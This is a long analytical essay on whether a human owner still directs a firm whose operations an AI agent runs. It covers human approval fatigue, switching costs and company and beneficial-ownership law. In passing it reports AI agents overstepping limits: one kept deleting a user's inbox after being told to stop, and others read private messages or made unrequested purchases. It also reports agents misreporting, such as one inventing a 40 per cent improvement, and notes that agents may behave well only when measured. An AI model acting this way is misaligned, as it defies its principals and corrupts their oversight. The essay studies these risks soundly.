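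A person can be asked to approve each of an agent's actions and still approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and were asked to approve the agent's actions. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

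The testers had no projects to lose, which probably made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting a product that replaces human approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Real users approve 97 per cent of requests for approval, but this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, which is some support for having an owner read a few large proposals and ignore the small ones.

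An automated check may well prevent more damage than a tired human would, but it does not give the owner any more control over the firm's direction. A program that looks for destructive commands cannot determine whether the owner wanted a second factory.

Mistakes that look like good work are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a fault that passed the supplied checks, though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, but these groups were small. Participants who often delegated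 work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

The owner of a battery factory may have more in common with the people studied in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action as it came up, and approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me first", and when the assistant asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions.

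Participants in every group felt that they had a high degree of control. Nothing real was at stake, and some may have liked the extras. Still, the result raises a concern about systems like Steve-001, which sends selected decisions back to the owner, because this protects the owner only if the owner thinks before answering.

After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named it as a core weakness of human approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes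 less often when doing so took extra work.

Poor information makes this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files, and some reports involved both problems. Because the paper examines only reports of harm, it cannot show how often review works.

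Experiments on AI advice are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. People abandoned their own answer for wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other, and they more often rejected correct advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists gave up a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent). *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that people defer to machines much less when they are experts doing tasks from their own work.

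These results are compatible with the poor ones because the pathologists and the people in the military study had made up their own minds before they saw the advice. An owner who opens a purchase order the agent has already filled in has no earlier judgement to defend.

This evidence greatly changes the second calculation for Harrow Cells. If the owner understood only 39 per cent of the reviewed spending, the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed faults, E would fall from 0.6 to about 0.24, and the agent's share by value would rise from 0.38 to about 0.73. At 13.6 per cent, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the share would be 0.87. These are rough illustrations, since spotting a planted fault is a different skill from knowing which supplier is best.

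### Depending on the agent

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner investigates the projects independently, but at Harrow Cells the agent writes the reports, shortlists suppliers and estimates their costs. It may also select the 20 decisions that the owner sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign everything off.

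One extension of the original model deals with part of this problem. The agent starts with information that would make the owner's investigation easier, and chooses whether to share it. The agent gains from a better-informed owner only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.95, sharing benefits the agent only if the owner's choice would give it more than 95 per cent of what its own choice would. An AI agent may not reason in this self-interested way. But agents also mislead people with no apparent motive, as HurumoAI's head of technology did when it invented a 40 per cent improvement. An owner therefore has two reasons to want a second source of information.

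In the basic model the owner can also overrule the agent at no cost. Aghion and Tirole relax this by letting the agent act first and making it cost the owner c to reverse the decision. The owner then overrules only when more than c is at stake. Suppose that replacing the agent at Harrow Cells would stop the factory for three weeks, at a loss of $2 million a week, and that the agent's way of running things costs the owner $400,000 a year compared with the owner's preferred way. The replacement would take 15 years to pay for itself, so the owner has good reason to keep the agent despite being able to switch it off at any time.

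The US military's attempt to remove Claude is the best-documented example of how long replacing an AI can take. In early March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon Officially Defines Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to the contractor Palantir, who called swapping one model for another "simple". The slow parts were security approvals, connections to other software and users' habits.

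The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition away from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Air Force Times found that some users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work.

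The Pentagon, an exceptionally powerful customer, needed roughly seven months to change supplier. A private factory could probably move faster, because approvals for classified networks are unusually slow. But the Pentagon was using Claude more like a chatbot, with no connection to weapons, whereas the agent at Harrow Cells runs the machines.

An owner can also lose the ability to take over. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation about industrial automation that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they would need when it fails. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions suggests how much that practice matters. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to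 7 per cent for everyone else. The study compares different people, so it does not show anyone losing a skill, but an owner whose last plant manager left three years ago is likely to be closer to the novices.

### The owner who never intervenes

An owner who is satisfied with an agent's decisions has no reason to overrule them. A passenger who never corrects the taxi driver still decides where the taxi goes, and an owner likewise still directs an agent that correctly anticipates what the owner wants. On this view, if an owner rarely intervenes, that could be a sign that the owner's direction is working very well.

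Aghion and Tirole's theory supports the objection. They suggest counting how often a boss overrules subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, because subordinates don't make proposals they expect the boss to refuse. An owner who never overrules anybody may therefore have complete control or none.

The agent's share of real authority, (1 − E)e, does not settle the question either, because it does not depend on α. Suppose B is $100, E is 0.002 and e is 0.95. Before the cost of checking, the owner can expect about $95 if α is 1 and about $19 if α is 0.2. The agent's share is 0.95 in both cases, although when α is 1 the agent does exactly what the owner would have chosen.

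A better test is whether operations would change if the owner wanted them to, and how soon. Suppose the owner of Harrow Cells decides that the grid battery should always hold half its charge in reserve for a local hospital, even though this lowers profits. The owner has to find out what the battery does now and tell the agent to change it. The agent has to follow the instruction, and keep following it when prices are high. Contracts with the grid operator also have to allow the change.

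Any of these steps can fail. Claudius soon went back to the discounts it had agreed to end. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop, even though she had clear formal authority over it.

How quickly an owner's instruction must take effect depends on the asset. A new setting for the battery could take effect within minutes and new truck routes by the next morning, but converting a factory to a different kind of battery takes months whoever is in charge. A fair comparison is how long a competent human manager would take to carry out the same instruction. The change also has to take effect before the damage becomes permanent. A three-day delay may not matter for truck routes, but it is far too long if the agent is about to sign a ten-year supply contract.

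A weakness of the test is that what the owner wants depends on what the owner hears. If the agent reports only good news, the owner will never want anything different, and a perfectly obedient agent would pass the test while directing the firm. The test should therefore be based on what the owner would want after talking to someone other than the agent, such as an auditor, a plant engineer or an unhappy customer. Even then, the answer is a guess unless someone runs a drill to find out.

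### Delegating, not looking, and being unable to act

An owner who reviews 20 decisions a day and changes none of them could be in any of three conditions:

| Condition | What the owner knows | If the owner wanted otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Willing delegation | Enough to notice a change that matters | Operations would change about as quickly as under a human manager |
| Inattention | Too little to notice | Operations would change on request, but the owner has no occasion to make one |
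| Inability to overrule | Possibly everything | Operations would not change, or would change too late or at a ruinous cost |

Delegating by choice is a normal part of business, and an owner who does it still directs the firm. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the practice of a boss who deliberately leaves small matters alone and steps in on important ones. The law has never required perfect control either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which states that control over an agent "will as a practical matter be incomplete".

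An owner who stops directing the firm through inattention can resume by paying attention again, but may not notice the lapse. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user of AI tools admitted to skipping checks on purpose and called it a problem of discipline. Another noticed the lapse only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

An owner who cannot overrule the agent has stopped directing the firm, even if they still legally own it. This can happen without any resistance from the agent if switching costs are high and no one else can run the plant. Both conditions can develop while the owner is still happy with the arrangement. An owner might begin by delegating willingly, check less after a good first year, and let the last experienced manager retire because she had nothing to do.

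The condition can also differ from one asset to the next. The owner of Harrow Cells might be glad to leave the truck routes to the agent but not know who now supplies the factory. The same owner might want to change how the battery trades but find that nobody at the firm remembers how to operate it.

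## Does company law reach someone who directs a firm without holding office?

Some people run a company without a valid appointment to its board, perhaps to avoid liability or because a court has banned them from being directors. They may put someone else's name on the register and give the orders themselves. UK company law has two concepts for such people. The *Companies Act 2006* says that "director" includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called", and courts apply this to a *de facto director*, who acts as a director without a valid appointment. The Act also defines a *shadow director* as a person whose "directions or instructions" the company's directors are accustomed to follow. An adviser, such as a solicitor or accountant, does not become a shadow director merely by giving the directors advice in a professional capacity.

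If a company goes on trading when it has no reasonable hope of avoiding insolvency, a court can make either kind of director contribute to its debts. Maitland Chambers' *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors* summarises a 2005 ruling that shadow directors would not usually owe a company directors' duties of loyalty. Parliament has since extended directors' general duties to shadow directors as far as those duties can apply.

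Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants* reports a High Court judgment of 28 August 2026 about a property company. Its registered director held the shares for someone else and, by his own account, just signed papers and managed the building work. Another man decided which creditors to pay, instructed solicitors, handled employment contracts and put the company into liquidation. The judge found no board meetings and no documented decisions. He held that the second man was a shadow director, because the registered director habitually followed his instructions, and also a de facto director, because he had taken responsibility for the company's affairs. Damages for letting the company keep trading while insolvent exceeded £900,000.

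### What courts look for

The standard descriptions of de facto and shadow directors come from *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994), which the UK Supreme Court quoted at length in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010). Mr Justice Millett said that a de facto director claims to be a director, and that a claimant must prove he did things only a director could properly do, not just work that a manager below board level could do. A shadow director claims not to be a director and "lurks in the shadows" behind the people who are. Millett thought the two categories hardly ever overlapped, but the Court of Appeal was less strict in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), and the Cavendish judge applied both categories to one man.

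In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal read the definition of a shadow director broadly, to cover people with "real influence" in a company's affairs, though not necessarily in all of them. An instruction counts whatever the parties call it, and advice can count too, unless a professional adviser gives it. Directors who think about what they are told and then usually follow it are still accustomed to act on it. For a larger board, the judge in *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004) wanted proof that all the directors, or a consistent majority, acted this way.

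Vistra's *The Deverell case* quotes Justice Finn, an Australian judge, as saying that "the third party calls the tune and the directors dance". Finn asked who in effect made the decisions, which is close to asking who has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Courts have been slower to find de facto directors, according to Mayer Brown's *Appeal Court guidance on de facto directors* (2014). In one 1996 case, a consultant who provided computer and management services had negotiated with a company's creditors and done part of a finance director's job, but the judge gave him the benefit of the doubt. Another judge declined to set a single test and asked whether the person was "part of the corporate governing structure", considering whether she had proper information and made major decisions. Courts give a lot of weight to control of the money. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd*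 describes a case in which controlling how three companies spent their income and paid their suppliers was enough to make two people directors or shadow directors.

Michael Holland and his wife set up 42 companies to employ contractors, mostly in information technology, and made another of their companies the sole director of all 42. When the contractors sent in timesheets, accounting software calculated each dividend, produced the minutes of a directors' meeting that approved it, and added a copy of Holland's signature. Nothing else authorised the payment. The companies owed more tax than they had set aside, and they collapsed with a shortfall of about £3.5 million. The tax authority argued that Holland had been their de facto director and was liable for the dividends.

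The Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. Holland had run everything, but as a director of the company that was the official director, so the majority attributed his acts to that role. Lord Hope thought that asking who was a company's "guiding spirit" would create far too much uncertainty. According to Humphreys' *Company Law*, a law firm's note on the case, the dissenting judges thought Holland's official capacity was irrelevant if he had the power to cause the payments and deliberately used it.

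Even a human with complete practical control might not legally be a director. The judges did not consider whether the software had made the decisions, and they had little reason to, since the software was applying a formula people had chosen. Lord Hope started from the principle that a company "can act only through human beings".

### The agent at Harrow Cells

Suppose the agent has run Harrow Cells for two years, and the owner has approved nearly everything in the daily 20.

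| Concept | Requirement | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | Real influence in the company's affairs | Yes |
| Shadow director | Directions, instructions or non-professional advice | Yes, in the proposals the owner reads |
| Shadow director | The directors usually act on them | Yes for the 20 reviewed decisions, doubtful for the other 9,980 |
| Shadow director | Is a person | No |
| De facto director | Does what only a director can properly do | Occasionally |
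| De facto director | Belongs to the governing structure | Arguably |
| De facto director | Is a person | No |

The doubt about the 9,980 decisions arises because a shadow director works through the board. The agent places orders and schedules shifts itself, and the owner does nothing that a court could describe as following an instruction. A court might treat the owner's standing aside for two years as acting on the agent's wishes, but that would stretch the wording. The more completely the agent runs the firm, the less the director does that could be evidence of following its instructions.

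Most of what the agent does also falls below board level. Routing 60 trucks, for example, is a manager's job. But a few times a year the agent might do a director's job, such as deciding to build a second factory or choosing which creditors to pay when money is short. A human in the agent's place would probably count as a shadow director because the owner always accepts her large proposals. If she made the big decisions openly and alone, she might be a de facto director too.

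The agent fails both tests in any case because it is not a person. In British statutes, "person" covers companies as well as human beings, but not software.

### Finding a person behind the agent

A claimant might try to hold someone else responsible, such as the agent's supplier. HMRC's *National Minimum Wage Manual*, the British tax authority's guidance for its staff, confirms that a company can be a shadow director. But a claim against the developer that trained the model looks unlikely to succeed, because the developer may have millions of customers and has never told the director of Harrow Cells to do anything. In a 2006 case, one company was a director of another, and the first company's sole owner and director escaped liability because he had taken no positive step in the second company's affairs. The judge held that being in a position to act was not enough.

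A supplier is more likely to be a shadow director if it adapts the agent to Harrow Cells, resets the agent's targets every quarter and decides when the agent may expand production. If the supplier's staff do this as part of their jobs, the reasoning in Hydrodam and Holland suggests that the supplier, rather than the staff, is the shadow director. Because the agent signs contracts, the supplier would have difficulty claiming that it only gives professional advice.

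The Act also has an exception for parent companies. For the purposes of directors' general duties, a parent does not become a shadow director of its subsidiary just because the subsidiary's directors habitually follow its instructions. A British company that copied Skyfall AI by buying businesses as subsidiaries and running them with its own agents could rely on this exception.

The strongest claim would be against an outsider who sets the agent's goals. Suppose the previous owner of Harrow Cells kept the password and still writes the agent's instructions, and the new owner approves whatever the agent then proposes. The claimant would need to prove that:

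- the previous owner gave particular instructions at particular times;
- they affected finance or governance as well as daily operations;
- the agent's proposals followed from them;
- the new owner regularly went along.

The agent's logs might provide better evidence than the Cavendish judge had. The court had barred the defendants from defending the claim after serious failures to disclose documents. The judge relied on oral evidence from the registered director and former staff, whom only the judge could question.

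The hardest part would be showing that the proposals followed from the instructions. If the previous owner tells the agent to stop paying a supplier, he has plainly caused the unpaid bills. If he tells it to maximise long-term profit, the agent still has to decide whether to build a factory, sell one or do neither, and he may be no better able than anyone else to predict the result.

In Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, the lawyer Jenil Jain offers a simpler answer. Indian law can hold a person liable for a company's offences if the board is accustomed to act on that person's advice, directions or instructions. Jain argues that only a person can give these, so liability falls on whoever configured the AI system, deployed it or habitually deferred to it. This approach would nearly always identify someone. But at Harrow Cells, the person who deployed the agent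 and deferred to it is the sole director, who is already answerable.

### A human on the board

Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every UK company to have at least one human director. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one, with a deadline of one to three months, and disobeying the order is an offence. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would require every director to be human, with power to make exceptions. By August 2026 that rule was in force only for limited purposes, so a UK company could still have another company as a director alongside a human, although Jain treats the rule as settled law.

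Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, goes further. Section 141(b) of its corporation statute, which Fagan quotes, requires every director to be a natural person. German law has the same rule for the management board of a stock corporation, whose members must also have full legal capacity.

These rules bar software from being a director, but software can still have great influence over a firm without holding that office. Jain recalls a Hong Kong venture fund that gave a program called VITAL a seat on its board in 2014. The fund's managing partner said it would not invest without VITAL's approval. A board of humans who had all promised to obey VITAL would satisfy the rules in London, Delaware and Germany on who may be a director. Similarly, the registered director in the Cavendish case satisfied section 155 while another man ran the company.

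The owner of Harrow Cells meets the requirement without doing anything. The rule gives creditors and prosecutors a human to pursue, but it does not require that human to make any decisions.

### The duty to supervise

Directors also have duties about how they do the job, and these come closer to requiring human direction. Section 173 of the Act requires a director to exercise independent judgment, and section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director can take advice but cannot simply hand over the role. In his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales warned that AI is challenging the assumption that each director brings independent judgment to decisions (Bell, 2026). He cited a survey of 638 American directors in which 35 per cent said their boards had brought AI into their oversight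 work.

*Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999) is the leading English case on a director's duty to supervise delegated work. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million in unauthorised deals while reporting large profits. The court banned three of the bank's senior executives from being directors. The judge held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who perform them to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise that work and keep knowing enough about the business to do their own jobs. How much supervision is necessary depends on the business and the director's role.

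This case should alarm an owner of Harrow Cells who only checks that the monthly accounts show a profit, because Leeson's superiors saw profits too. Sincere faith in the agent might not protect the owner, because Erskine Chambers' *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Francesco Costa* (2026) reports a Supreme Court ruling that the test for whether a director has breached the duty to promote the company's success is "an essentially objective one".

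But reasonable supervision may involve little human direction. Fagan expects that once an agent outperforms human specialists, directors could meet their duties by making sure that it still does, perhaps just by checking that the software is up to date, much as accountants aren't expected to redo a spreadsheet's arithmetic by hand. Fagan also cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, who argues that boards must keep some discretion to overrule the AI. That would preserve the owner's formal authority but not necessarily any real authority. Directors might even have a duty not to overrule a good agent if doing so usually makes things worse.

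Some lawyers take a much stricter view. IT-Online describes an article from the University of Fort Hare arguing that South African directors may delegate their duties only to a natural or legal person, which an AI model is not. Courts are unlikely to apply this literally to operating decisions, because that would rule out the software that already bids for grid batteries every five minutes.

Enforcement is weak while the firm is doing well. Directors owe their duties to the company, and the only shareholder of Harrow Cells is the director who might have breached them. A regulator or an injured outsider could still sue over a particular harm, but nobody has much reason to complain that the owner has stopped paying attention. Hydrodam, Holland, Cavendish and Barings all reached court after a company had failed. A profitable firm could operate for years without its owner's direction, and no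 court would have reason to ask who was running it.

### Control through shares

Delaware added a definition of a *controlling stockholder* to its corporation statute in March 2025. It matters when a company makes a deal in which the person who controls it has a personal interest, because approval by independent directors or the other shareholders can then protect the deal from challenge in court. A person, counted together with affiliates and associates, is a controlling stockholder if they:

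- own or control a majority of the votes in board elections;
- have a right, by contract or otherwise, to bring about the election of nominees of their choice who make up a majority of the board;
- have power equivalent to a majority owner's because they hold at least a third of the votes and also have managerial authority over the business.

The agent at Harrow Cells has plenty of managerial authority, but under this definition that authority counts only together with a third of the votes. A contract could give someone without shares the right to choose the board, but neither the agent nor its supplier has such a contract. The owner is therefore the controlling stockholder, and would remain so even after years of not reading the firm's reports.

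The fixed threshold also excludes some humans. Rockefeller, with 14.5 per cent of the votes at Standard Oil of Indiana, would not qualify. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, with about 22 per cent of the votes at Tesla, had controlled the company in the negotiations over his own pay, although the state's supreme court later restored the pay award. The new definition gives companies more certainty because courts look less at who was actually in charge. That may be a sensible way to protect minority shareholders, but Harrow Cells has none, and the definition was not designed for identifying who runs a factory.

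### Trustees and subjects of law

Fagan expects automation to shift the emphasis from company law towards trust law, which governs people who look after property for someone else's benefit. Managers owe duties of loyalty and care because they have discretion and could misuse it. Fagan argues that when a machine can compute the right decision, managers have less discretion. A manager then "begins to resemble more of a trustee than a director", because the remaining job is mostly to protect the company's property.

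This argument fits the grid battery's bidding program but fits a general agent less well. Luna and Mona used discretion to run a shop and a café, rather than computing the answer to a well-defined problem. That discretion had moved from a human manager, who would owe duties, to an agent that owes none. Fagan limits the argument to the extreme end of automation and accepts that no corporation today has eliminated managerial discretion. A trust also needs a beneficiary who can hold the trustee to account, and at Harrow Cells the same person would be both.

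Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law in the sense that their behaviour either complies with the law or violates it, although they are not legal persons. In his example, a founder tells several agents to research a market, design a product and prepare a pitch for investors, and then leaves them alone. One agent might break a website's terms of service, another might copy a patented design, and a third might mislead the investors.

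Calling AI agents subjects of law, as Kolt does, is more useful than calling a truck one for breaking a weight limit, because agents can take a rule into account. Claude did so when it refused to enter a false date of birth. Kolt doubts that punishment would have much effect on agents. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, a very capable agent might be impossible to switch off, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. He sees more promise in designing agents to treat the law as binding, though he admits that such agents are hard to tell apart from ones that merely behave well when measured.

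If this worked, it would prevent many of the wrongs that company law now punishes after they happen. But it would not put the owner back in charge, because an agent can obey every law and still direct the firm.

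## Whom do ownership registers name when an AI agent runs the firm?

Courts usually ask who was running a company only after it has failed. Ownership registers record names while companies are still trading, so they seem like a better way to find out early who directs a firm.

Governments set up these registers to identify people who hide behind companies. A company can open a bank account or buy a building in its own name, but its shares may belong to a second company, and that company's shares to a third one abroad. Beneficial-ownership rules require companies to trace this chain to a human being, whom the law calls a natural person. European Union law defines a *beneficial owner* as "any natural person who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity", as quoted in Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF),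 an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. According to its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), the aim is to stop criminal gangs, the corrupt and sanctions evaders from hiding dirty money behind anonymous shell companies.

### The search for a name

FATF's standard sets out a search in three steps:

1. *Ownership.* Find any human being with a controlling share of the company, usually above a threshold such as 25 per cent.
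2. *Control by other means.* If nobody has such a share, or the person who has it may be a front for someone else, find whoever controls the company in another way, such as through a contract or a family tie.
3. *The senior managing official.* If that also fails, record the human being in the top management job.

Shares that someone holds through other companies count too. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering rulebook, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), multiplies the shares along each chain and adds the results. Someone with 40 per cent of a holding company that has 50 per cent of Harrow Cells would own 20 per cent indirectly, which is below the threshold. If the same person also held 10 per cent directly, the total would be 30 per cent, making them a beneficial owner.

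One human holds all the shares in Harrow Cells, so the search for its owner ends at the first step. The British register would list that person in its top band, for holders of 75 per cent or more of the shares. The entry would be the same whether the owner visited the factory every morning or had not read a report for three years.

That entry is accurate and complete. Under the EU regulation, a company must record each beneficial owner's name, date and place of birth, address, nationality and identity number, and the nature, extent and starting date of the interest. It must report changes within 28 days and check the information at least once a year. None of these details would reveal who chose the factory's suppliers. FATF reports that countries prevent misuse of companies more effectively when they combine information from several sources, such as the companies themselves and a public registry.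 Combining sources makes a false name easier to catch, but the name registered for Harrow Cells is genuine.

### Ten trusts and one official

Now suppose ten unrelated family trusts each own 10 per cent of Harrow Cells. The trustees live in different towns and approve every proposal at the annual meeting. They have appointed one human director, a retired engineer who receives a small fee for signing what the agent prepares.

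No trust reaches 25 per cent, and none can choose the board alone. The trustees have no agreement to vote together, and the agent is not a human being. FATF's procedure therefore leads to the senior managing official, who is the retired engineer. The register would name only this engineer, who decides almost nothing.

Recording the engineer does not make him the beneficial owner. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), from a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, notes that the fallback leaves the definition of a beneficial owner unchanged. It also proposes identifying the people behind at least the 20 main shareholders or controllers when nobody else is identified. That would be an improvement for an investigator following money, because it would cover the people behind all ten trusts.

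The EU regulation may already go nearly as far. When trusts have an ownership interest in a company "individually or cumulatively", the people behind the trusts are the company's beneficial owners. On a broad reading, the ten stakes count together, and the company would have to list everyone who set up, manages, supervises or benefits from any of the trusts. If each trust has one founder, two trustees and three beneficiaries, the register could contain 60 names without including anyone who runs the plant.

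### What counts as control

Andres Knobel points out in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that most definitions rely on share or vote thresholds, although people can control a company without holding shares. British, European and American law all have a second test for such people.

The UK test, in the Companies Act 2006, covers an individual who "has the right to exercise, or actually exercises, significant influence or control" over the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, either formal or real authority is enough. Official guidance treats the ability to direct a company's activities as a sign of control. It also includes people outside the board who regularly direct a significant part of the board, a category that overlaps with shadow directors.

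The EU regulation defines control as the ability, directly or through others, to influence a company significantly and impose "relevant decisions" on it. An owner who could step in but never does therefore still has control. The power to appoint most of the board, distribute profits or shift assets counts as control, and the regulation recognises informal arrangements as well as legal ones. It also requires companies to check ownership and control in parallel, whereas under FATF's approach the search can stop once a large shareholder is found. For investment funds, the beneficial owners include anyone able to "define or influence the investment policy".

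The US Corporate Transparency Act uses the phrase "substantial control", which a person has under the Treasury's rules if they direct, determine or substantially influence important decisions, such as selling the main assets, making a major investment or ending a line of business. Senior officers have it automatically.

| | UK | EU regulation | US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | More than 25% | 25% or more | At least 25% |
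| Other test | Significant influence or control, by right or in fact | Possibility of significant influence and of imposing decisions | Substantial control, including over important decisions |
| Who can qualify | An individual | A natural person | An individual |
| If nobody qualifies | The company declares that it has no registrable person | The company explains why and lists its senior managing officials | Senior officers count in any case |

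Of the three laws, the American one has the wording that comes closest to describing what it means to direct a firm. If the agent at Harrow Cells were human, its decision to build a second factory would probably be enough to meet the American test. A human in its place might well meet the British and European tests too. But all three laws count only human beings, so a company that applied the tests perfectly would still not name the agent.

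The tests do work when a human directs the firm through an agent. If the previous owner of Harrow Cells kept the password and still wrote the agent's instructions, the British register should name that person alongside the current owner. If a software supplier controlled the firm in this way, investigators could look for the people who controlled the supplier. But investigators would find nobody besides the current owner if the agent made the decisions itself, within broad goals the owner had set years earlier.

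### Where the rules apply at the end of 2026

The UK register covers most British companies, and anyone can search it for free. Companies listed on certain stock exchanges are exempt because they disclose large shareholders elsewhere. Since November 2025 the government has been phasing in identity checks for directors and for the people on the register. A company owned by the ten trusts would probably have to state that it has no registrable person, so readers would at least know that none had been found. The engineer would appear only as a director.

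The new EU regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Until then, EU countries use national laws based on older directives, with a similar ownership threshold and the same fallback to a senior official. Access to the registers is narrower than in Britain. eucrim's *ECJ* reports that the EU's highest court has accepted rules that limit access to people who can demonstrate a legitimate interest. A researcher looking for AI-run firms might therefore have to justify a search just to learn who owns them.

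The United States has moved furthest away from registration. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies had to report their beneficial owners from January 2024 (Weber and Issar, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*, 2026). In March 2025 the Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, issued an interim rule exempting all domestic companies. On 11 August 2026 the Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it already held about Americans (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The final rule took effect three days later.

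Some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state must still report to FinCEN, but only about foreign individuals. If Harrow Cells were formed in Canada and had a Canadian owner and a factory in Ohio, it might have to file a report. If it were formed in Ohio instead, it would not have to report, whoever owned or controlled it.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. They argue that it covers more than 99.9 per cent of the original reporting companies and in effect repeals the Act, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The Treasury answers that the law allows it to exempt classes of companies and that the reports burden small businesses without enough benefit. The states also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the data, which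 they say it plans to finish by February 2027. If the court acts too late, the states could get the duty to report restored after FinCEN has deleted the old reports.

The original American rules exempted companies with a US office, more than $5 million in annual sales and more than 20 full-time American employees, on the theory that such businesses were unlikely to be shells. A battery factory with 300 workers could use this exemption, but an automated firm like Harrow Cells, with 15, could not. The later exemption for domestic companies removed that difference.

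### Companies with no human behind them

Knobel, who leads the Tax Justice Network's research on beneficial ownership, has written two articles about companies that AI creates or controls. One of them, *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), distinguishes creating a company from controlling it. A person might use AI to fill in the forms, or even to invent a false identity, and still make all the decisions. Knobel compares this to the familiar use of nominees, people who lend their names to somebody else. The case is harder when a person registers a company and leaves control of it to AI.

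Knobel also excludes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, because the person who chose the prices still controls the result. But in his view, a founder who merely pays for a system with substantial autonomy, without understanding it, has no actual influence over the company's decisions and could not reasonably count as its beneficial owner on the basis of control. The law might still count the founder as a beneficial owner on the basis of ownership.

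Knobel's argument goes too far for the ordinary owner of Harrow Cells, who can replace the agent without understanding how it works. The EU definition requires only the possibility of imposing decisions. The argument is stronger for an owner who can no longer overrule the agent in practice, although a register would still name that owner as the shareholder.

Knobel's second article, *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), appeared in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, with a note that the views were his own. It describes a criminal who uses AI to build a web of companies with false identities. Even if AI creates and controls a company, Knobel writes, "there should be a human" who ultimately benefits. The rest of the article argues that a human beneficiary does not always exist, although people sometimes take the quoted line to mean that one does.

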